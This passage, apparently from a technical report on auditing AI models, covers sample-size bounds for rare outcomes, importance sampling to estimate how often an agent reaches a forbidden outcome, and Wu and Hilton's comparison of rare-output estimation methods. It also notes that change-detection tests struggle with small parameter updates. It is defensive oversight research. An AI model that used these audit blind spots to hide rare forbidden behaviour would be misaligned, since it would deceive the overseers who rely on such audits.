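None of these tests measures the frequencies the designer cares about. The most sensitive ones react to changes far too small to matter for a 50/50 choice. But Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that every method they compared had trouble detecting training that changes only a small set of added parameters, which is how several of the calibration methods in this report train models. An auditor can use one of these tests as an alarm, but should also rerun some of the original audit at regular intervals. If each audit uses 1,070 draws, the difference between two measurements of a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

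### Rare outcomes

If an outcome never appears in n draws, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An auditor who sees none in 1,000 draws can rule out only rates above 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws with no occurrences. Estimating a small rate takes more draws than bounding it. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, estimating the rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 draws.

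An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can use *importance sampling*, which makes a rare outcome more common during the test and then corrects for the change. Suppose an agent reaches a forbidden outcome only if it makes two unusual choices in a row, each with probability 0.001, so the outcome's true rate is one in a million. If the auditor makes the agent take each unusual choice half the time, about a quarter of the runs reach the forbidden outcome. Each of these runs gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004, and the average over all runs, counting the others as zero, is again about one in a million. A few hundred runs give a useful estimate. In a real model, it is hard to know which choices to make more common.

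Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods on a related problem, estimating how often a random input makes a model output a particular token. The models ran at temperature 0, so each input always gave the same output and only the inputs were random. They tested small models with one, two or four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of tokens from Python code. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion inputs, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually not have produced the token even once.

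Two of the methods use importance sampling. One scores each input token separately by how strongly it pushes the model toward the target output, and samples the high-scoring tokens more often. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.

The other two extrapolate from the model's internal numbers without needing an input that produces the rare token. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The more complex one splits the model's final internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It then pairs the first part from every sample with the second part from every sample, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

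Both importance-sampling methods had lower average errors than the recombination method. The bell curve did worst and was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Scoring tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

These results are somewhat optimistic for an auditor. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. An auditor of a new model usually wouldn't have known probabilities to fit a curve to. Importance sampling also fails if it cannot find any input that causes the rare output. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but it is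 easy to estimate how often the code occurs by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because of cases like this, despite its larger errors.

The experiments cover single tokens at temperature 0, but an agent usually reaches a forbidden outcome through many steps, some of them random. The methods also require access to the model's weights or internal values. An outsider who can only send prompts would need about three million samples with no forbidden outcome to rule out a rate of one in a million.
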